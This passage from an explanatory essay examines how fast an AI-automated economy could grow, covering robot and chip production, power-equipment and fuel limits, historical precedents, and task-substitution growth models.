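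Computing is the less certain of the two costs. Binder assumes, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and takes this figure from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times that many and costs 425,000 dollars, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. People work only about 2,000 hours a year, so a server running constantly could replace about 130 of them, at around 3,300 dollars each. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At a hundred times the central estimate, each worker's computing would cost about 330,000 dollars, far more than even the tenfold case allows for. However, the cost of running AI of a given ability is falling quickly, so a high cost would probably delay rapid growth more than prevent it.

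Binder argues that robot hardware is already dexterous enough and lacks only a competent controller. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but engineers had to program each movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks. Factories could also be redesigned so that machines need less dexterity.

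These examples show that simple hands can do skilled work. The six-week figure also relies on machines doing it at a person's speed, thousands of times in a row, without breaking parts or themselves, and the examples are much weaker evidence for that. Remote-controlled machines still needed a human operator, so firms had no reason to use them where a person could do the job directly, and nobody tested how they would compete in an ordinary factory.

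### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar doubling time with simpler arithmetic in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research group Forethought that they describe as rough. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, then run factories staffed by robots, and eventually build very small machines that copy themselves much faster.

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones while AI advised them and planned the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. They also estimate that people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to about a tenfold increase in physical output.

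This is the weakest of their estimates. The data show that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average and that the best firms are around three times as productive as the average, but the idea that AI instructions could close those gaps is a guess. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is much more cautious about the gap between firms. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. AI might close only about a third of such differences, a gain of less than 20 percent, because the rest reflect things like location, pricing and measurement error. Doubling the manual workforce with the same machines would raise output by only 59 percent under the textbook production function. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* says that metal and chemical plants typically run day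 and night already.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robot factories could reproduce themselves by comparing the value American manufacturing added in 2022, $2.6 trillion, with its physical capital of $5.4 trillion. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce value equal to their physical capital. After allowing for construction time, round-the-clock operation and better management by AI, Davidson and Hadshar judge that the stock of robots could double in about a year or less.

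They check this against what a robot could earn. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and they assume a robot would do six times as much work because it would run day and night and be more productive per hour. A robot costing $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months. They raise this estimate to between one and two years because someone would have to build new factories, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. For comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

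Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with the idea of comparing output with capital. The two estimates agree partly because they share this method, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots. This assumes that factories, power plants and everything else robots need get cheaper at the same pace.

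*The Industrial Explosion* uses biology as evidence for the last stage. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so complex things can reproduce that fast. But flies don't have to build infrastructure such as power stations, and Davidson conceded in the discussion of the paper that it is unclear whether anything like a fruit fly could rebuild an economy. Doubling times of days are therefore speculation about future technology and have much less support than the estimate of a year.

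### How much would people reinvest?

In the same discussion, Davidson said the estimates implicitly assume that people reinvest everything. He reckoned that doublings would take five times as long if people kept reinvesting only about 20 percent, as they do now.

The effect could be even larger, because an economy has to replace worn-out machines before it can grow. In the one-good example, if people reinvest only half of output, growth falls from 0.59 per year to 0.5 × 0.67 − 0.08 = 0.25, and output doubles in 2.7 years. If they reinvest 20 percent, growth is only 0.05 per year and output doubles in 13 years. To reach 30 percent growth, they would have to reinvest just over half of output.

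They would have a strong reason to save more than now. At 0.59 per year, someone who put off spending a dollar for two years would get back more than three. Binder uses a standard model of this choice, which the economist Frank Ramsey introduced:

$$g = \frac{r - \rho}{\eta}$$

Here r is the maximum self-reproduction rate. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value the future simply because it is later or might never come. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Setting ρ to 0.10 and η to 1.5 gives 0.33 per year, close to Binder's 0.32. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the average answer for η was about 1.35.

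Those estimates come from economies with ordinary returns, and no country has ever offered all its savers 59 percent a year. People might save much more, as the model predicts, or governments might tax the returns and spend the money on the public. Binder expects competition between firms and between countries to push reinvestment up. Depending on the saving rate alone, the doubling time could be anywhere from a little over one year to more than ten, so saving matters as much as anything in the tables.

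### Would the recipes still apply?

The tables describe factories in 2017, which were designed around human workers. Using their recipes for a robot economy probably makes the estimate too low, because a robot economy could keep the old recipes and would change them only if something else worked better. The exception is when an old recipe is no longer available, for instance because the good ore has run out.

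When *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets production recipes change, the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year. Using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner also raises it, because a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

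Older production methods could help too. Over seven decades, the maximum rate for the US economy more than halved because firms replaced workers with machines and needed more capital for each dollar of output. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could make sense again if workers were nearly free. Binder is most confident about removing the offices and much less sure about the other gains. The faster figures also assume that AI eliminates all time spent on permits and administration. Better production methods would probably raise the rate, but it is hard to say by how much.

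Price changes alone wouldn't affect the estimated growth rate, even though the tables are in dollars and prices would change enormously. If the price of steel doubled and nothing else changed, car makers would spend twice as many dollars on steel per car, but mills would need half as much machinery per dollar of steel, so the two changes would cancel out.

The main problem is that each row of a table combines many products. The capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each of the 398 detailed industries the average for its group. If makers of machine tools need much more capital than other machinery makers, the calculation won't reflect that. A coarser calculation with 45 industries gives a rate of 0.54 per year for the United States with free labour at today's hours, compared with 0.61 using the detailed tables. This suggests that grouping products doesn't change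 the result much, although neither version has detailed capital figures.

Input-output tables have a good record over short periods. In 1945, Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But a fully automated economy would change far more in five years than the US economy did then.

The calculation also leaves out foreign trade, treating everything the United States imports as if American factories made it by American methods. This makes sense for the world as a whole, which has nobody to trade with, but American methods may not be typical. Binder therefore repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data are unreliable, the results ranged from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, or doubling times of 1.8 years and 1.0 years respectively. The 18 countries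 do not include China, the world's largest manufacturer.

### Who would buy it all, and does GDP matter?

At the maximum growth rate, nearly all buyers would be firms that wanted machines to make more machines. This can continue only while investors expect someone to want the final products. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Starting from a fully automated economy as large as today's, growing tenfold would take about four years at a growth rate of 0.59 per year, or seven at 0.32. So saturated demand could limit growth within a decade. People would also need money to buy these goods. If their wages disappeared, demand would depend on how much owners spent and governments redistributed.

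GDP might also grow much more slowly than physical output. When goods become very cheap, they usually count for less in GDP, because statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it. If machine-made goods fell to 20 percent of spending and their output grew at 0.59 per year while output of everything else stayed constant, real GDP would grow at only 0.12 per year. The gap would probably be smaller during the build-out, when much of the spending would go to factories and machines.

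Binder prefers physical output to GDP as a measure because it determines how many houses, power stations or weapons a country can build, and it is the better measure for that purpose. But GDP also includes things people want that a steel mill can't provide, such as a nurse's time or a home in a particular place. So if machinery doubled every year or two, people could make far more, but world GDP might not rise fast enough to count as explosive growth.

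## Which physical inputs would run short first?

Electricity would probably run short first. In Binder's simulation of a newly automated US economy, machinery output doubles within months, but the output of electricity and other utilities takes at least 2.4 years to double, and more likely about four. Power equipment is already scarce, and by the summer of 2026 buyers of some gas turbines faced a wait until 2031. Shortages of robot parts and advanced chips could also slow growth in the early years, and cheap oil would run out within a decade of full automation. Metals would limit growth much less.

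### Why growth would start slowly

The maximum rates in the last section apply to an economy that already makes mostly capital goods. To reach that point, machinery would have to rise from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and new machinery factories need machines that only existing factories can make.

To estimate how long this shift would take, Binder divided the US economy into 71 industries and computed the fastest route from today's mix of output to the fastest-growing one. The route specifies how much of each industry's capacity to use at each moment and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and all materials, replacements and new equipment must come out of current production. Households continue to consume as much as they do now, and net exports stay at their present level.

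An industry can double quickly if it is small and needs little capital. Machinery and primary metals are so small today that the rest of the economy can easily supply the buildings, steel and tools for a second set of factories. Utilities are harder to double quickly because they are already large and need far more capital. Binder's figures imply about $7.60 of equipment and structures per dollar of yearly electricity sales, compared with about $1.50 for the average US industry. Because everything else needs energy, Binder treats utilities' output as the best single measure of the economy's physical size.

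The table shows how many years utilities take to double, and then to double again, if plants run around the clock. The construction lag is the average time between using materials in a new plant and getting output from it.

| Share of output reinvested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above present consumption | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
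| Half | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30 percent | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then over 3.3 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand fast enough to use the money. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. The country has about 50 trillion dollars of buildings and equipment, but people still use most of it, and houses are of little use in making steel.

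The amount that investors put in at the start also has little effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, they build a separate sector of automated factories that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 percent of GDP each year, about what the country now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1 percent. A sector that doubles every year grows 128-fold in seven years, so investing 130 times less delays the doubling of total output by only about seven years.

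Early in the boom, investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and builders. Binder therefore expects the prices of physical goods to rise during those years, and thinks factories might hire more people until the robots arrived.

These estimates assume near-perfect coordination, with every future shortage known and prepared for in advance. Real investors would hesitate, and robots would take time to learn to build quickly. But the economy may have shifted towards capital goods before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition. A bigger problem is that 71 industries are too few to reveal a shortage of one component. For example, the official accounts put power transformers in the same industry as washing machines, even though a washing machine factory can't quickly switch to making transformers.

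### Delays and lasting limits

Some shortages delay growth by a few years, while others permanently lower the growth rate. Suppose one economy doesn't grow for four years and then doubles every year, while another doubles every two years from the start. After eight years, both are 16 times their original size. After twelve, the first is 256 times its original size and the second is 64 times.

Most of the shortages in the news in 2026 are queues for equipment, which delay growth but disappear once suppliers have built enough factories. An input lowers the long-run growth rate if each additional unit always takes a lot of capital or a long time to make.

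### Robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms was much larger, at 570,000 a year, but was doubling only every eight years.

They found that precision reducers would run out first if demand suddenly became almost unlimited. These gearboxes turn the fast, weak rotation of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Factories already make enough cameras, batteries and bearings for many times more robots. A basic humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, among others. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000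 humanoids a year, even if robot makers got the entire supply, which other industries also need. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Making them requires precision to a few thousandths of a millimetre but no clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

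New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant to make robots takes six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 construction workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. The world already makes tens of millions of cars a year, so these numbers are small by comparison.

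If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, that 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Binder's simulation has about 20 million robots in use around its fourth year, which would require production near the top of the plausible range. Binder therefore seems somewhat optimistic about the first few years. But Denain and Rivière don't count robots that help build other robots, and these would speed up later growth, so the shortage looks like a delay of perhaps a year or two.

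### Chips

The number of chips an automated economy would need depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. If it takes as much as the last section's central estimate for the brain, replacing all 165 million American workers would require about 1.3 million servers, or 10 million AI chips. If it takes a hundred times as much, replacing them would require a billion chips.

Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck. He argues that even at pessimistic costs, chip production needs only a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy, which could make up for long production times by building more capacity. He applies this argument to an economy already built for growth, not to how fast today's factories could expand. He also says that he has not studied chips in detail and that his tables may not show a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

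That concession matters because his capital figures are calculated as if a leading-edge chip plant were an average maker of computers and electronics, although such plants are among the most expensive factories in the world. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. For advanced chip production to double every year, ASML and its specialised suppliers would have to double their output every year too.

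Production time alone would not prevent this. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make, according to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In the one-good formula from the last section, a three-month lag lowers growth from 1.0 to about 0.82 per year, which is still fast enough to double in about ten months. Binder expects AI to cut the 90 days to about 30. But a new plant must also adjust its process until enough of its chips work, a delay that Binder thinks AI can shorten but not eliminate.

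So the physics of chip-making doesn't rule out yearly doubling, but Binder's calculation doesn't show that the supply chain could support it. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing as the brain, Binder agrees that chips could slow growth a great deal, though not for long if AI keeps getting cheaper to run.

### Turbines and transformers

The data centre boom is already testing how fast the power industry can expand. In July 2026, GE Vernova had contracts for 116 gigawatts of gas turbines (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026), but it shipped only 3 gigawatts that quarter. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The company planned to reach a yearly rate of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. That is growth of about 11 percent a year, which would double the rate in nearly seven years.

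GE Vernova's competitors have similar queues. Jaffe (2026), an energy writer, puts the backlog at 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts for Mitsubishi's large turbines, and says new GE Vernova orders will be delivered in 2031. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that yearly demand had passed 100 gigawatts, more than triple the average in the decade before the pandemic. The executive blamed limited capacity across the whole supply chain, not a lack of money or customers.

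New power plants also need transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it for use. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites estimates from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that large transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the largest, which connect power plants to the grid, take 144. A data centre takes only about two years to build, so developers now order power equipment before they have customers. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract with Microsoft that the turbines will serve.

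A study from Johns Hopkins University projects that the US supply of transformers and related equipment could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030. Its lead author, Yury Dvorkin, points out that a finished data centre or power plant is useless if nobody can connect it to the grid (quoted in Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Data centres could account for up to two thirds of the shortfall, and a trade disruption would raise it to 25 percent (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*).

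Transformer manufacturers are expanding, but slowly. Hitachi Energy plans a $528 million transformer factory in Mississippi, with construction due to begin in late 2026 and production in 2029, according to *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026). The mills that make the special steel for transformer cores are also at capacity, according to the industry executive Dunlop in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (2026). More transformer factories will therefore add little output until there are more steel mills to supply them.

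But long waits are weak evidence of a lasting limit. A power transformer takes only about three months to make once work begins, and the rest of the wait is time in a queue. Binder therefore leaves such queues out of his maximum growth rates. GE Vernova would take about five years to deliver the 116 gigawatts under its current plan, but less than three if its output doubled every year from 20 gigawatts.

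The time it takes to build new factories affects the transition more. A half-year average lag corresponds to projects that take about a year. If projects took two years, the table's one-year column would apply, and the first doubling of electricity would take 5.8 years at a 50 percent reinvestment rate. The doubling time rises roughly in proportion to the lag. If every project took as long as Hitachi's factory, the first doubling would take a little over seven years.

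Robots working day and night should be faster than that, and much of today's delay comes from permits, which a later section covers. But the first new factories would still depend on today's builders and suppliers, so the first doubling seems at least as likely to take six years as four.

### Metals

Miners dig the richest ore first, so an economy that needs much more metal has to use poorer ore. If the ore contains half as much metal, miners must process twice as much rock and need roughly twice as much equipment per tonne of metal.

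Copper is the most important case. The average copper content of mined ore fell from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy would require about as much new copper as people have ever mined. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that ore would fall to about 0.37 percent copper in an economy twice today's size and 0.25 percent in one five times as large. At 0.25 percent, each tonne of copper would need twice as much mining equipment as now.

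At ten times today's size, the grade of copper ore would fall to about 0.15 percent. Below about 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock. Its atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Aluminium could replace much of the copper well before then. An aluminium wire conducts 61 percent as well as a copper wire of the same thickness but weighs a third as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. It also makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. Iron, the main metal in a fast-growing economy, is also plentiful. Even in an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of iron would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment as today.

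Mining is only about 1 percent of US output, so poorer ores would have little effect on growth. Binder finds that they would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 per year over the first few doublings. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall by only 0.008.

Production of a few minor metals might be harder to expand. Dysprosium helps the magnets in electric motors withstand heat, and most of it comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. It occurs mixed with other rare earth metals, so producers must process 50 to 100 tonnes of material to get one extra tonne of dysprosium. Motors can use other magnets, but common ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Shortages of such metals would make some machines heavier or more expensive, and an average over the whole mining industry doesn't measure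 how much that would affect robot makers.

### Oil, coal and gas

Fuel is a more serious problem than metal because it is used up when burned. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels of oil and could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far went into making the buildings and machines that exist today. Doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during the build-out.

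Oil would run short around five to seven years after full automation, based on Binder's analysis in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In the main text, a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust reserves. The appendix gives a limit of about twice today's capital stock, though its own figures suggest somewhere between two and a half and three and a half times. The difference has little effect on timing, because in the table's central case electricity output is twice today's after 4.3 years and four times today's after 6.6.

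Oil would become expensive before it ran out. Middle Eastern oil is profitable at about $27 a barrel, while Arctic oil needs a price of about $90. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital as it does now, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 per year.

Natural gas would last longer. People have used only about 16 percent of the recoverable supply, which could support an economy eight to ten times today's size. Coal would last longer still.

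The climate would limit fossil fuel use before supply did. If the economy kept its present mix of fuels, three doublings of energy use would raise carbon dioxide emissions to eight times today's level. Binder calls the consequences of burning coal on this scale catastrophic. Unlike the effects of a turbine shortage, the damage comes later and falls on everyone, so a country could grow faster for some years by ignoring it. Whether climate slows the expansion therefore depends on governments.

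### Growth on electricity alone

An economy could avoid this problem by replacing fossil fuels with electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants. Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines do. On that assumption, the economy would need 1.42 times as much electricity.

| Source of energy | Maximum growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
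|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels with four-hour batteries at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

These rates leave out construction lags and consumption. Binder expects an electrified economy to take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs. Power supply is a lasting limit because each new factory needs new power plants, which take a lot of capital to build.

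*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares industries, in its fourth part, by how long they take to produce enough to replace themselves. A power industry that uses today's solar panels needs about 1.6 years to produce as much electricity as it takes to build its replacement, counting all its suppliers. This limits its growth rate to about 0.64 per year, even with unlimited supplies of every other input. By the same measure, the present power industry takes about a month, and iron and steel take less than three weeks.

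The solar figure of 0.45 is probably too high for factories that run day and night. Four hours of storage won't keep a steel mill running until morning, and the calculation leaves out extra transmission lines and backup plants. More batteries would solve the problem but need more capital. A real grid would combine several power sources, which should help.

Better technology could also raise the limit. Solar panels today last about 25 years, far longer than a fast-growing economy needs. Binder describes thin panels designed to last one year. With storage and long-distance lines, they could generate as much energy as it took to make them within about ten days. These panels would need a type of solar cell that nobody has deployed at scale, so they are a poor guide to the first years after full automation.

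Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, reaches a compatible conclusion from economic theory. In his model, only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can sustain growth in the long run. Either the source must return much more energy than it takes to make and use inputs that can substitute for one another, or it must be made by robots that are themselves made using robots and energy. An automated solar industry would meet the second condition.

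Waste heat would eventually limit growth on Earth too. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and six more doublings would raise that to about 1,150 terawatts. If nuclear plants supplied all of it, the heat would warm the planet roughly as much as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Solar panels would add less heat, since most of the sunlight they capture would have become heat anyway.

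### Has industry ever grown this fast?

Production of single products has sometimes grown quickly. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which war caused a sudden jump in demand, and compared yearly growth in production before and after the jump. A yearly growth factor of 2 means that output doubled in a year.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
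| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| World production of small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

Binder's maximum rate with lags, 0.59 per year, means growth by a factor of 1.8 each year. All the cases from the Second World War grew faster than this, some much faster, and Denain and Rivière note that such growth can continue for years if demand lasts. Still, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency.

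These cases are good evidence that an economy can quickly change what it makes, but much weaker evidence that a whole economy can keep doubling. Much of the growth came from existing plants, such as American car factories that switched to military vehicles, and the rest of the country supplied steel and power. Field argues in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018) that wartime mass production had little relevance to the post-war economy because the country never again needed that mix of goods. In Binder's economy, steel, power and machinery all have to keep growing together, with no larger economy to draw on.

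China is a better comparison for that. Its economy grew an average of 9.5 percent a year for four decades, doubling about every 7.6 years. In Binder's central case, electricity grows about 17 percent a year during its first doubling and 35 percent during its second. The first rate is nearly twice China's average but lasts only four years. Clancy accepts that the fastest Asian growth, which at times reached double digits, makes a further acceleration more believable, but points out that a sudden supply of intelligence did not drive that growth.

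The data-centre boom is a less encouraging comparison. US demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, or about 25 percent a year. Supply fell behind, and Dunlop reports that prices rose roughly 80 percent in five years. GE Vernova's total orders in the third quarter of 2026 were up 96 percent, according to the German market report *GE Vernova* (2026), but the company planned to expand turbine production by only about 11 percent a year.

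Turbine manufacturers are probably cautious partly because a factory has to earn back its cost over decades, and they can't be sure that the boom will last. In a fully automated economy, they would have much stronger reasons to expand and wouldn't have to find and train workers. But to double the electricity supply in about four years, they would have to raise production much faster than GE Vernova now plans to.

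## What if some tasks still need people?

The calculations so far assume that machines can do everything. If people still had to do 5 percent of tasks, a fixed workforce would eventually limit output, however many machines there were. In a standard growth model, that limit could be from about 4 to 70 times what people would produce without machines. The limit depends heavily on whether displaced workers can take up the remaining tasks.

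### Weak links and the Baumol effect

A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and limits the output of everything that depends on it. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. According to Conversable Economist, the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer, the economist who compared the isolated regions, to develop a theory that the weakest part of a complicated process limits the whole.

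Suppose half of a country's workers make goods, the other half teach, and families always want goods and lessons in the same proportion. If factories become ten times as productive, most factory workers can move to schools, so that 91 percent of all workers teach and the country produces 82 percent more of both goods and lessons. Another tenfold improvement in factories raises output by only 9 percent. Even if goods needed no workers at all, output would only be double what it was at the start.

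Prices change too, because schools have to pay wages that compete with those in factories even though a teacher gives no more lessons than before. A lesson becomes ten times as expensive relative to goods, and teaching rises from 50 to 91 percent of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. It slows growth because an economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by spending, and the industries that improve fastest may end up with a smaller share of spending.

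Health care, education and construction are the usual examples of slow-moving industries because much of the work still takes a person's time. Demand can add to the effect. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*, a commentary on a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, that people spend more of their income on things like health care and education as they get richer.

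The same effect can keep a fast-improving input, such as computers, from earning a larger share of income. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, total factor productivity in the US computer industry grew 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, about ten times as fast as in all American business since 1950. Yet the share of business income that went to owners of computers and related equipment rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to about 3 percent. Firms use vastly more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen even faster. We would expect this if computing can't easily replace the other things firms need. The figures come from 2024, however, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

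### What unlimited machine work would add

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. They combine tasks with the formula

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that machines and people do, αᵢ is the task's importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so a task's term shrinks as the economy does more of that task. With an infinite amount of the task, its term falls to zero and the task stops being a constraint, but the other terms remain.

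In a competitive economy, each term's share of the total equals the task's share of costs. If tasks with a combined cost share s become unlimited, a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. Solving for output gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited software would raise GDP by only 0.9 percent. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. Under this formula, automating coding much more completely would still hardly affect GDP by itself.

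Automating all work that people could do remotely on a computer would bring a larger gain. Jones and Tonetti assume that this work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. An unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by about 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (they give 18 percent). This one-time gain equals about nine years of growth at 2 percent.

The result depends heavily on σ. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if people did all the work, every task was equally important, and machines then took over 95 percent of the tasks.

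| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Unlimited software | Unlimited computer-based work | 95 percent of tasks, nobody changes job | 95 percent of tasks, all workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain | 20-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.5 percent | 11 percent | 2.1-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 percent | 50 percent | 20-fold | 400-fold |

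Jones seems to have moved towards lower values of σ. According to Conversable Economist, he writes in his latest article that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent, which is what the formula gives at σ = 0.2.

These calculations are useful for estimating how much cheap software or office work would add to output if firms used it only for its current purposes. But better software can also run machines that take over other tasks, and better office work includes better research. The formula excludes both effects, along with anything displaced workers would produce in other jobs.

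### Could workers move to the remaining tasks?

If everyone who now works at a computer switched to the remaining jobs, the number of workers in those jobs would double. If the new workers did the jobs as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19, under the same assumptions. If the country eventually also doubled the equipment used in the remaining tasks, GDP would be 2.4 times its original level.

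Movement matters even more when machines can do almost everything. With 95 percent of tasks automated and σ at 0.3, the formula gives 20 to the power 0.43, or a 3.6-fold increase, if nobody changes job. If all workers move, each remaining task has 20 times as many people. That multiplies output by another 20, for a total of 72. In general, the increase with full movement is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

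where β is the share of tasks that machines do. Erdil and Besiroglu's example of a hundredfold increase also assumes that everyone moves.

Most of the gain doesn't require everyone to move, because so few people do the remaining tasks at the start:

| Share of displaced workers who move | Output, σ close to 0 | Output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 percent | 2.9 times | 10 times |
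| 25 percent | 5.8 times | 21 times |
| 50 percent | 10.5 times | 38 times |
| All | 20 times | 72 times |

Often workers would not need a new job. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and a radiologist who spends less time on it can do more of the rest. Uber drivers are in a different position because a self-driving car takes over their whole job.

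Workers whose whole job disappears may find it hard to switch. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) treats how easily they can switch as depending on which tasks each skill can be used for. The possibilities range from every skill being useful for only one task, so that nobody can move, to anyone being able to do any task. Real workers are somewhere in between. Someone who loses an office job could probably learn to help in a nursing home within months, but would need many years to become a surgeon. AI instruction might shorten the training.

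The speed at which workers leave automated tasks also matters. Restrepo finds that they leave gradually if a shortage of computing power holds automation back. If computing power is plentiful and what's missing is a method for automating a task, employment in that task can collapse as soon as someone finds one. Such a sudden change would leave many people retraining at once, and output would stay nearer the top of the table for some years.

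Binder's industrial calculations assume full automation, but on these figures an economy could grow twentyfold, which is more than four doublings, while people still did one task in 20.

However, the twentyfold figure starts from an economy without machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81 percent of tasks in American business in 2023, counting work such as threshing grain that people gave up long ago. Going from 81 to 95 percent leaves each worker with about a quarter as many tasks, not a twentieth. With unlimited machines and free movement, their model implies that output would rise about 8.5-fold at σ = 0.3, and only 3.8-fold with σ close to zero. Growth would average more than 30 percent a year only if the 8.5-fold rise took about eight years or less. The 5 percent of tasks left to people would therefore hold back today's economy much sooner than the larger figures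 suggest.

### Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth

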